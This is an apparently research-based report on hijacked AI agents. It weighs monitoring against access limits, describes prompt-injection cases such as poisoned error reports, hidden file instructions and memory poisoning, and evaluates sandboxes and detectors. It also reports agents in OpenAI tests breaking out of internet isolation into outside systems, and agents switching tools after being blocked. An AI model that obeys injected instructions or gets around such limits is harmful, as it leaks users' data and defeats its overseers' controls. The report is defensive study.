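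In the second case, the provider might have strong evidence, because few legitimate customers send a model tools for controlling a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attackers tried to disguise other parts of the job. Their prompt described reading configuration files, API keys and database layouts as ordinary development work that the model should never refuse. Coding agents do routinely read such files, so a provider that saw only those steps could easily mistake them for a developer's session.

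Attackers have many unmonitored models to choose from. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models, in more than 130 countries. Many probably run models too weak for a complicated attack, but an attacker needs only one that is good enough. On 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool.

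Honeypots give defenders back some of this view. Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests, including many attempts to use stolen keys. But a honeypot records only the attackers who choose it over a real server. It also can't detect a hijacked agent that uses a local model on its owner's laptop, because that agent has no reason to contact a stranger's server for its next instruction.

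## Restricting access instead of watching machines

Outsiders may be unable to detect a hijacked agent that uses a local model on its owner's laptop until it signs in to an account or opens a web page. Sceptics of monitoring think this won't change, so they would rather limit what any agent can do with the accounts, data and services that defenders control. For example, a booking site can refuse to sell ten nonrefundable rooms in one order without knowing whether the order came from a customer, her agent or someone who has hijacked the agent.

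*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere, argues that designers should treat an agent's language model as an untrusted component and enforce limits on it from outside the model. Operating systems treat programs this way. They give each program limited permissions and check its requests, without trying to work out whether it is trustworthy. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents, and in all of them data reached somewhere it shouldn't have. The researchers made that diagnosis in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many future attacks the limits would stop.

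A test in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* supports the sceptics. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step sent the employee's Amazon cloud keys to an outside server, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the theft. It also warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

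Better models help. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt.

### Limits at the receiving service

Checking whether a payment exceeds a limit is easier than recognising a disguised instruction, which is an open-ended problem. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of an agent that approves invoices. The agent may approve up to $50,000 for registered vendors, and a person must agree to anything above $10,000. If a disguised instruction makes the agent approve $1.2 million, the payment still fails because the limit applies even when the model has been fooled.

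The check has to be ordinary code, since an attacker could mislead a second model too. The agent must submit the vendor and the amount as separate fields so the code can compare them with the company's records. A hijacked agent could still approve a false invoice for $9,900 from a registered vendor, so the service also needs a limit on the total.

These checks work best on the server that carries out the action. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, applies them to agents that administer Kubernetes, which runs a company's programs across many machines. The Kubernetes server refuses any request from an agent's account to delete a program or reduce it to zero running copies. The same rule applies if an attacker steals the agent's token and contacts the server directly. The design's access tokens permit only actions that both the user and the agent are allowed to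 take. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works.

Narrow permissions are harder to write for a general agent, which might summarise a file, run some code and query a customer database in one session. O'Reilly proposes attaching permissions to actions instead. The agent starts with no dangerous permissions, requests one when it needs it and loses it right after the action.

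If the booking site asks Alice to confirm on her phone, the site should write the message itself, so that a hijacked agent on her laptop can't reword it. The message should include the hotel, the number of rooms and the total price. NIST's worry about automatic approval has some support. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Approving could easily become a habit at that rate, though the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably harmless.

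### Isolating the agent program

The device's owner can also confine the agent itself. Claude Code's optional sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in its project folder, but denies network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic designed for people who can't be expected to judge a shell command, runs its code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine.

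An isolated agent can still leak data through a destination it is allowed to contact. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher put a file in a user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account, and the network filter allowed this because the address was Anthropic's. Anthropic now blocks requests from Cowork's virtual machine that carry any key except the one it issued to that machine.

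Isolation can also hinder monitoring. EDR on the laptop can't inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterward, though it admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Choosing the actions before reading the text

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to stop untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. It uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program before the agent reads anything from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text but can't use tools. For Alice's hotel booking, the program might be:

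```
reviews = get_reviews(city="Lisbon", max_price=150)
best = quarantined_model("Which hotel is best?", reviews)
book_room(hotel=best, rooms=1)
```

A malicious review can't change `rooms=1` or add a payment, because the planning model never reads the review, but it can still cause the quarantined model to choose the attacker's hotel. To limit this kind of harm, CaMeL records where each value came from and can apply a rule before a tool uses the value. For example, a rule can allow private data to be sent only to people who are permitted to read it.

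*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed.

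The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. One agent would read a poisoned web page or database record, and a coordinating agent would copy the text into a message to a third agent, which treated the message as its user's request. After Peters-Gill and colleagues began sending instructions and untrusted data separately, no attack succeeded.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is worse than the "comparable task performance" that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) attributes to CaMeL in the earlier AgentDojo tests. A plan written in advance works better for booking a hotel than for a repair whose next step depends on what the agent finds.

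Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, also object that CaMeL adds delay and forces developers to restructure their applications. Their framework avoids these problems by relying partly on the model's reasoning to reject malicious text, but that reasoning is what the sceptics least want to depend on.

### Tracking data through an agent's commands

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, where one command can start a dozen programs. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply information-flow control to these commands. Each piece of data carries a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When a command combines data, the result is untrusted if any input was, and its permitted readers are those common to all the inputs:

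readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and observes which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It lets a request leave the machine if all the inputs were trusted or if the recipient is allowed to read all of them. Otherwise Flowsh blocks the request, and the agent can ask the user to approve another attempt. Flowsh holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the rules allow it or the user agrees.

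Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes on 17 office-style tasks, 19 attacks and the 89 shell tasks of Terminal-Bench, running each one three times. These are the results with nobody available to approve exceptions:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 51 of 51 (100%) | 94.1% | 77.9% |
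| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings | 3 of 39 (7.7%) | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The first row shows 100% because the test gave the attacker full control of what the model did once a hidden instruction reached it. The three successes against the standard sandbox came from one attack that worked on all three runs. Flowsh stopped that attack too, but it completed fewer tasks than the standard sandbox in both sets. It finished every office task that used only trusted data and 12 of the 33 runs that involved untrusted data.

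Flowsh looks much better when a person can approve exceptions. With approvals, the agent completed 88.2% of the office tasks and 67.8% of Terminal-Bench, needing 1.2 and 0.4 approvals per completed task, respectively. The lax sandbox would have needed 6.7 and 9.7 to be equally safe. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first approval request was for the attack itself. However, the approver in these tests never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether real people would decide well. Flowsh also made the agent 17% to 34% slower.

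### Agentjacking with the limits in place

A package installed through Agentjacking could steal a developer's credentials, and The Next Web notes that an attacker could then go on to the systems that build and run the company's software. The limits would affect the attack differently:

| Limit | Does it need the device owner? | Effect on the attack | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | No. The account holder and the service set them. | The thief gets less access, for less time. | Anything the credentials allow before they expire |
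| Checks at the service | No | GitHub could refuse to release code that a colleague hasn't reviewed. | Permitted actions, such as copying private code |
| Confirmation on another device | No, but the account holder must respond. | A person can stop a deletion or a release. | Approvals out of habit |
| Isolation | Yes | The package can't contact an unknown server. | Damage to the project, and leaks through permitted services |
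| CaMeL | Yes, and the agent's maker | The plan has no step for running a command from the report. | Misleading advice, and repairs the agent can't finish |
| Flowsh | Yes | The package can't send out cloud keys without approval. | Damage to the project, and mistaken approvals |

With the settings from the tests, Flowsh would probably interrupt the attack twice. The error report is untrusted and, in most companies, private, so the agent would need approval to contact a public package registry after reading it. A developer who wants the bug fixed might well approve it. If the package then opened the file of cloud keys, Flowsh would block its next request to the attacker's server and show the destination, which would make that request much easier to refuse.

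The package could still alter the developer's code, because those settings let untrusted commands change the project folder. If nobody noticed, the company might release the altered code to its customers.

An employer can set the first three limits for company accounts even when the developer works on a home computer. If the computer's owner hasn't isolated the agent, the package can still take personal passwords, family photographs and anything else the developer can open.

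### The case for watching anyway

Supporters of monitoring reply that agents need broad permissions to be useful. The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but agents in it completed only 2.2% of Terminal-Bench tasks, too few for a viable product. Someone also has to turn a request like "fix the outstanding errors" into exact permissions before the agent knows what the errors are. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that doing this reliably is an unsolved research problem.

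People also make mistakes when they set limits. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. A hidden instruction could make the agent ping a hostname that contained secret keys, which would send the keys out in the DNS query. In 2025, researchers found an expired domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations and bought it for about five dollars. O'Reilly describes how an agent following injected instructions could send customer data there.

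Agents can find gaps in access limits on their own. During OpenAI's internal tests, agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet used a shared package service to get around the restriction. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this happened because the limits were incomplete, and that it doesn't discredit restricting access. That is fair, but defenders need a way to find out when their limits are incomplete, and monitoring is the obvious one.

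Revocation also depends on monitoring. Tang and Saadé recommend that an agent's authorisation should change with its observed behaviour and other signs of risk. A service that enforces limits can collect some of this evidence without access to the laptop, because it can log every request it refuses. If an invoicing agent suddenly tries to approve $1.2 million, its owner has good reason to investigate.

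For websites and other outsiders, the sceptics have the better starting point, because a limit on a transaction works even when detection fails.

### What an outsider may do after a detection

A defender who suspects a hijack can often act before finding out who is responsible. Tang and Saadé make this point about revoking access. But most alarms about a rare attack are false, so it makes sense to start with steps that are easy to undo. For example, the booking site could hold Alice's order for an hour and phone her.

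If that isn't enough, a service can cancel the tokens it issued. Cowork's virtual machine gets its own token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without signing the user out. If an agent uses Alice's password, the site must either suspend her whole account or let the agent continue. After Agentjacking, the employer would also have to replace every key the package could have copied, because the thief could still use the copies after the agent was stopped.

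New credentials may not be safe either. Coker reports in Infosecurity Magazine that attackers can leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. The agent then reloads the malicious instructions each time it starts, so its owner needs to clean it before giving it new credentials. A website's operator can advise the owner to do this but has no right to do it for them.

### What happened with botnets

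Internet providers have long had to deal with infected machines that belong to their customers. RFC 6561 (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, IETF, 2012) gives guidance on how providers can notify those customers. A provider can email, phone or write to the customer, or use a walled garden, which restricts the customer's connection and displays a page about the infection.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, studied customers whose devices had caught Mirai, malware that infects cameras, routers and similar equipment. The walled garden cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, while email alone had no observable effect compared with sending nothing. Hijacked agents would be harder to clear, because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory but would not remove a malicious instruction that an agent has saved to disk. The provider would also need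 to recognise the hijack from encrypted traffic before it could justify restricting anyone's connection.

Courts have sometimes let US authorities go further:

- **Coreflood, 2011.** The FBI replaced the botnet's control servers and told infected machines to stop running the malware. Signals from infected US machines fell by about 90% within two weeks, although the malware could start again when a machine restarted.
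- **Microsoft Exchange, 2021.** The FBI deleted web shells, which gave intruders remote control, from hundreds of email servers without asking the owners first. It didn't repair the flaw that had let the intruders in.
- **Qakbot, 2023.** The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which sent infected machines an uninstaller. Investigators had found more than 700,000 infected machines. Microsoft reported new Qakbot attacks that December.

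These operations worked because the authorities could take over a control server or identify a malicious file. A hijacked agent may involve neither, since its instructions can arrive through Sentry or Cloudflare, which no court would shut down for this, and the agent is a program its owner chose to install. A court could authorise removing a known malicious package, but deleting sentences from thousands of people's agent memories would be much more intrusive and easier to get wrong.

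A simpler option is for the companies that host the attacker's material to remove it. Sentry can delete a false error report, and a package registry can remove the package the report recommends. Neither step requires a court order or access to anyone's laptop, and both protect developers whose agents haven't yet read the report.

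## Can a hijacked agent be told from one doing its job?

Sentry can delete a false error report only after somebody notices that agents are acting on it. This is hard to notice because harmless agents set off many of the alarms that security companies built to catch intruders. For a week in June 2026, Sophos recorded which of its blocking rules AI agents triggered on customers' Windows computers. Rules against credential theft made up 56.2% of the hits, counted by number of machines, and rules against suspicious ways of running code made up 28.8%.

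The rule that fires when a program decrypts a browser's saved passwords and cookies produced 42.6% of the credential hits, more than any other credential rule. Other hits came from Python programs. In one case, Claude closed the browser and then ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials. Sophos wrote one of the execution rules more than five years ago to catch attackers who disguise PowerShell commands with a particular kind of text formatting, and agents now write commands that look much the same.

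Three seconds after Sophos blocked Codex's last attempt to download Python with one Windows tool, Codex switched to another. Sophos notes that this kind of switch separates a live intruder from a simple malicious script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that behaviour alone can't even separate agents from ordinary developer software.

Sophos calls its figures a first pass. They don't include the agents that triggered nothing, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. Sophos also couldn't confirm that every case was harmless. For example, Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos didn't have the script's contents. Elastic had similar trouble with the Mac whose Claude Code session opened a tunnel to the internet. The session repeatedly contacted a login page until the page responded. Malware checks in with its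 controller this way, but a developer waiting for a web app to start might do the same.

### When an attack looks identical to an update

More careful analysis might settle some of these cases, but others may be impossible to tell apart with the records a detector has. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent's "self-state", the memory, instruction and configuration files that shape its later behaviour. An agent has to update some of these files to do its job, but a hijacked agent can use the same permission to save an attacker's instruction, which may then influence every later session.

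Suppose Alice's travel assistant adds a line to its memory file. It might write "Alice prefers quiet hotels" after a normal conversation, or "Alice prefers Hotel Aurora" after reading a malicious hotel review. The two lines are the same length, so a detector that receives only the account, the file, the type of operation and the number of bytes gets the same record in both cases and has to flag both or neither.

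Chen and colleagues call the information a detector receives a projection of the event. If π(x) is the projection of event x, and D is the detector's decision, the argument is:

if π(attack) = π(update), then D(π(attack)) = D(π(update))

A better algorithm can't get around this. On such pairs, a detector that flags 90% of the attacks will also flag 90% of the matching updates. Only the right additional information can help. The text of the memory file would show that the two lines differ, but the detector would still need a way to check whether Alice had ever mentioned Hotel Aurora.

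The argument is close to true by definition, so its importance depends on how often real attacks match ordinary work. Chen and colleagues don't claim that all attacks do. If an agent contacts a server that its task never requires, that contact differs from legitimate activity, and a well-written rule can catch it. They also accept that an agent's later behaviour may reveal that it was hijacked.

### Nine detectors and 55 attacks

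Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker had already hijacked the agent, then tested whether the operating system's records would reveal what the agent did to its own files. They built a lightweight agent modelled on OpenClaw and gave it four kinds of work: coding, research questions, system operations and general assistance.

They used 176 normal runs to train the detectors that needed training and kept another 60 for testing. The agent changed its self-state in 32 of those 60 runs. They also made 55 attack runs. In 35 of these, a poisoned message, file or tool result led the model to save the attacker's content. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the attack directly from the agent's account, for example by deleting a file or making it unreadable.

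Five Linux tools recorded every run: inotify and fanotify, which report file changes; auditd, which logs system calls; eBPF probes; and Sysdig, which captures system activity for later replay. In a separate check, their combined records included all 16 kinds of change that the researchers tried, so the detectors didn't fail for lack of basic evidence.

Chen and colleagues tested nine detectors, including these seven:

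| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the self-state files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Changes that match a rule written for these files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual provenance graphs | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical baseline for each kind of work | Unusual size or timing of a write | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
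| CART, a decision tree | Patterns in the size and timing of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a small set of decision trees | The same patterns | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE's result fits the projection argument almost perfectly. It flagged all 32 normal runs in which the agent had changed its own files and none of the 28 in which it hadn't. It was detecting file changes, and nearly every attack involved one. STIDE caught every attack, but it also flagged 26 of the 28 normal runs that changed nothing, so its perfect true-positive rate is very little evidence that it can tell attacks from normal runs.

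FIGS raised far fewer false alarms, but it works only when an agent writes to a file and the records show how the file's size changed. That was true of 23 attacks, and FIGS missed ten of them. It could not assess the other 32, which included deletions and permission changes. CART caught two more attacks than FIGS with the same number of false alarms, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

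These results probably overstate how hard it is to detect hijacking in general. Every attack targeted files that the agent may legitimately change, where attacks are most likely to look like normal work. Chen and colleagues also set up AIDE and Falco specifically for these files and didn't test a commercial EDR product. The normal runs came from only 20 scenarios on one agent program, so the false-positive rates could be quite different on real laptops.

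Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found the same overlap in another kind of record, the log of an agent's tool calls. In the attack, someone plants an address in the agent's memory, and the agent later looks it up and emails private data to it. An agent that looks up a colleague's address and writes to them makes the same two calls, so a detector that flags any memory lookup followed by an email will flag both. Over 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, this detector had false-positive rates of 24.7% to 57.6%, depending on the model.

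Leong also tried checking the recipient, which flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. Combining the two checks still flagged 45% of them.

### Tracing, blocking and undoing changes

A provenance graph can link a changed file to whatever the agent read beforehand. Chen and colleagues compared 21 attacks with 21 normal runs of the same tasks. In all 42, they could identify the changed file and trace the change to the agent, so a successful trace did not distinguish an attack from a normal run.

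The link to what the agent had read was present in 12 of the 13 attacks where it could be checked, and in all 13 of the matching normal runs. In the other eight pairs, the text had arrived in a user's message or over the network, so there was no source file to find. Provenance is useful for investigating a suspected attack, but here it didn't distinguish the attacks from the normal runs.

Blocking changes had a similar drawback. Chen and colleagues tried to protect the agent's main memory file against six operations: overwriting it, adding text, emptying it, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and resetting its permissions before overwriting it. Making the file read-only stopped three of these, and giving ownership to the administrator stopped a fourth. The agent could still delete or replace the file because it controlled the folder. Three stronger Linux controls stopped all six,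 but they also rejected an update that the operator had approved.

Backups worked better. When the agent's account could reach the backups, an attack could destroy them along with the original files. Backups under a separate account survived, and in a further test Chen and colleagues restored the exact original files after all eight attacks. Restoring a backup loses any legitimate work saved since it was made, an average of 0.15 changed items per coding session and 2.09 per operations session. Someone also has to choose a backup from before the hijack, which requires knowing roughly when it happened.

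### One real alarm in 2,100

Even FIGS's fairly low false-positive rate would be a serious problem if hijackings are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are, but suppose that attackers hijack one session in 10,000. A million sessions would then include 100 hijacked ones. FIGS flagged 13 of the 55 attacks if the 32 it couldn't assess count as misses, and 3 of the 60 normal runs. At those rates:

- Real alarms = 100 × 13/55 ≈ 24
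- False alarms = 999,900 × 3/60 ≈ 50,000
- Share of alarms that are real = 24 ÷ (24 + 50,000) ≈ 1 in 2,100

If each alarm took five minutes to check, analysts would spend more than 4,000 hours finding 24 hijackings, and they would miss the other 76. The two detectors that catch nearly every attack would raise even more false alarms for each real one. About one AIDE alarm in 5,600 would be real, and about one STIDE alarm in 9,700.

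The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for FIGS's false-positive rate runs from 0% to 13.3%. But even a detector that caught every hijacking would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% for half its alarms to be real. An experiment with 60 normal runs is too small to show whether any detector has a rate that low.

Alerts at real companies suggest that the calculation is plausible. The security company Intezer sorted the alerts that AI tools and agents had triggered at its customers (*When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, 2026). It classified 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running with its permission checks off, and 0.02%, or about one in 5,000, as real attacks.

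The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a version of the same article, reports about 73,000 AI-related alerts out of 16.9 million, so there were roughly 15 attacks. It also reports that monthly AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June. These figures omit attacks that nobody recognised and attacks that triggered no alert.

Published tests of detectors tend to hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

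Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors, which read an agent's tool calls. One scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless sessions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Even so, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real if 2% of sessions were attacks, and only 0.4% if 0.1% were. At the 2% attack rate, the share of real alarms also depended on the harmless sessions, ranging from 3.9% when all of them were difficult to 11.7% when none were.

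### Hijackings that EDR did catch

Device monitoring has caught real hijackings. Chandran and Kavitha's *How Malicious Plugins Transform AI Agents Into Insider Threats* describes one that the security company CyberProof investigated. A widely used coding agent had a malicious skill (an add-on package of instructions and scripts) whose name suggested a routine approval process. The agent was set to run commands without asking, and the skill's scripts went through the passwords saved in two browsers within 15 minutes.

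Every program involved was legitimate and signed by its maker, so checks for known malware found nothing. EDR flagged the activity because the scripts read the browser's password database, called the Windows function that decrypts it, and changed memory protections in the Python process. This is good evidence that at least one existing control can detect a hijacked agent.

Sophos's EDR rules fired on harmless agents for decrypting browser passwords much as a hijacked agent might, so catching a hijacked agent doesn't show that EDR can tell it from one doing its job. The alert is still useful, since few people want any program reading all of their passwords, but somebody has to find out why the agent did it. Chandran and Kavitha advise investigators to collect the prompt history, which can show whether the action came from the user, a malicious skill or hidden instructions.

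In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported another catch. The company, which sells computer security software, found a file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents automatically read files with this name for instructions. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the file contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious, and Forever stopped the agent before any code ran. Forever couldn't determine how the file had got there. A blocklist can recognise a known package even if nobody realises the agent has been hijacked, so a new package would have been a much harder test.

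A controlled experiment gives more encouraging results. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran Codex in an isolated virtual machine and checked its system calls against fixed rules. The rules prohibit reading secrets, changing files outside the project folder, running programs from untrusted places and contacting servers that aren't on an allowlist, which the defender can extend for a particular task. They gave Codex skills containing malicious scripts from five categories of attack, and it carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. The rules caught 14 of those 18 attacks and raised no alarms in the other seven runs or in another 25 without the malicious instruction.

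All four misses involved the same attack. The script added the attacker's server to the project's Git settings, so that the agent might later send code there. The change was inside the project folder, where the agent is allowed to write, and developers sometimes want to make this change themselves. The experiment therefore supports both sides, because simple rules work well when an attack does something the task never requires but fail when it uses a permission the agent needs.

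There were no false alarms in 32 runs, which is promising but doesn't prove much about rare attacks. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. The test tasks were also tidier than a week of work on a developer's laptop, where agents decrypt browser data and download programs with unusual tools for legitimate reasons.

### Giving the detector more context

Chen and colleagues suggest giving detectors information that ordinary file and system records leave out, namely the agent's current task, the purpose of each self-state file, and whether the agent is supposed to be updating that file. They also propose sending updates through a separate trusted program or allowing them only at set times. If Alice's assistant could update its memory only after she confirmed a preference, a change made while it was reading hotel reviews would stand out.

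The user's prompt is probably the most useful addition. AgentSight collects it alongside system calls. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, gives a second language model the prompt and the agent's actions so far, and that model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck leaves out the results of tool calls, where attackers usually hide their instructions, so the second model is harder to mislead.

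Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two collections of agent sessions, AgentDojo and AgentDrift. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* looks for evidence inside the agent's own model. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise when the agent is being hijacked. The last column below applies each detector's rates to the example of one hijacking in 10,000 sessions:

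| Detector | Evidence | Hijackings flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGS | Size and timing of file changes | 23.6% | 5% | 1 in 2,100 |
| AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo | User's request and agent's actions | 88.3% | 3.8% | 1 in 430 |
| AlignmentCheck on AgentDrift | User's request and agent's actions | 87.4% | 31.3% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Probe on the model Qwen3-8B | The model's internal activity | 97.4% | 5% | 1 in 510 |

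The tests used different attacks and different harmless sessions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the extra context clearly helps catch more hijackings. It does less to reduce false alarms, which matter more when attacks are rare. The probe catches about four times as many hijackings as FIGS, but it would raise some 50,000 false alarms per million sessions. It also needs access to the model's internals, which only a model provider or the owner of a local model has.

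Knowing where the agent's data came from can help too. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares each action with the user's prompt and the source of the values the action uses, and sends the few unclear cases to a language model. It blocked 96.8% of attacks and preserved 96.4% of harmless use. It did worse on agents that work with GitHub or online shops. Those agents often take values from text that strangers wrote, such as a bug report, and a vague user request doesn't show which values are acceptable.

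Agentjacking is a similar case. Because the developer asked the agent to fix the outstanding errors, its decision to install a package doesn't look suspicious, although a package that steals cloud keys does. Rules derived from the task in advance could narrow what counts as normal, but they are as hard to write as narrow permissions.

### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies measured a detector on ordinary people's machines over a long period with a known number of hijackings. A trial that did so could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would recruit a few thousand people who already use agents, including some who aren't developers, and, with their consent, record their system activity, tool calls and prompts. At random times, the researchers would expose some of the agents to hidden instructions with harmless payloads, much as Tenet did with its test package.

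Each detector would then score the same sessions three times: with system records alone, with the user's prompts added, and with each task's expected limits added as well. The researchers would have to set the alarm thresholds beforehand, and the analysts who check the alarms shouldn't know which hijackings are staged.

The staged attacks wouldn't have to be as rare as real ones, because researchers could measure the true-positive and false-positive rates separately, then calculate what share of alarms would be real at any given attack rate. A few hundred staged hijackings would give a usable estimate of the true-positive rate, but the false-positive rate would need far more data. A detector would have to process about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate is below 0.01%.

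A trial of 30,000 sessions is feasible. Elastic already collects agent records from more than 1,100 machines, which would produce that many sessions in under six weeks at one session per machine per working day. The trial should run longer than that, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other.

The attackers in the trial should also know how the detectors work. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that carried each attack, one detector's true-positive rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still have hijacked the agent, but a live trial would show this. They also recommend testing on tools that are new to the detectors and reporting false alarms separately for each kind of harmless session.

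If prompts and task limits brought the false-positive rate down to about 0.01% while the detector still caught most of the staged attacks, companies could reasonably rely on the detector to find hijacked agents on devices they manage. If the false-positive rate stayed above 1%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real at the attack rate used here. Companies would then do better to keep the records for investigations and rely on access limits to prevent damage.

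## How many agents can be found at all?

A trial like this would show how well detectors work on agents they can already observe. But a detector catches nothing on a machine where nobody has installed it, and nothing from an agent it can't find. If hijackings are spread evenly across all agents, then:

share of hijackings caught = share of agents found × true-positive rate

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Snyk that security teams see about a third of the AI their organisations use. At that coverage, AlignmentCheck, which has a true-positive rate of 88.3%, would catch only about 29% of hijackings.

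The estimate is weak because it comes from customers of Snyk's own discovery tools and covers AI use in general, not just agents. It also treats what Snyk found as the total, so if Snyk missed some AI, security teams probably see less than a third. Asking employees wouldn't resolve the uncertainty. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis also cite, 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing when they used AI.

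### What agents leave on a laptop

Canale and Soulis studied which agents an employer could find on a managed Windows laptop. They sort agents and the software around them into nine classes, and the evidence into six layers. Some classes can leave evidence in every layer and others in only a few:

| Class | Examples | Layers that may hold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex | 6 |
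| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT's desktop app | 6 |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | 6 |
| Assistants inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | 6 |
| Programs that run local models | Ollama, LM Studio | 6 |
| Browsers and extensions with agents | Comet | 5 |
| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI, Browser Use | 4 |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | 3 |
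| Supporting software | Model Context Protocol servers, automated browsers | 5 |

The researchers compared Claude Code with a short Python script on the same workstation. Both contacted Anthropic's models and ran commands, but Claude Code left traces in all six layers and the script in only two:

| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | `claude.exe`, in a recognisable folder | None, because the program is just `python.exe` |
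| Running processes | Two kinds of shell | One shell |
| Network | A connection to Anthropic | A connection to Anthropic |
| Installation | An editor extension, a package and a launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | The time of its last activity | None |

When the script stops, the shell and the connection disappear. Windows may keep a record that Python ran, but many harmless scripts leave the same record.

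Packaged products are much easier to find because a defender can search for their names. The security company DTEX lists OpenClaw's window titles, folder names and usual local port. Its list also includes "clawdbot" and "moltbot", two earlier names for OpenClaw, so even a search for a well-known product needs regular updates. A home-made script has no product name to search for, so it also isn't on Microsoft Defender's list of supported agents.

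### The same program without the AI

A defender could try to find unnamed agents by their behaviour, but other programs behave similarly. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. Package installers and code editors with built-in terminals do much the same.

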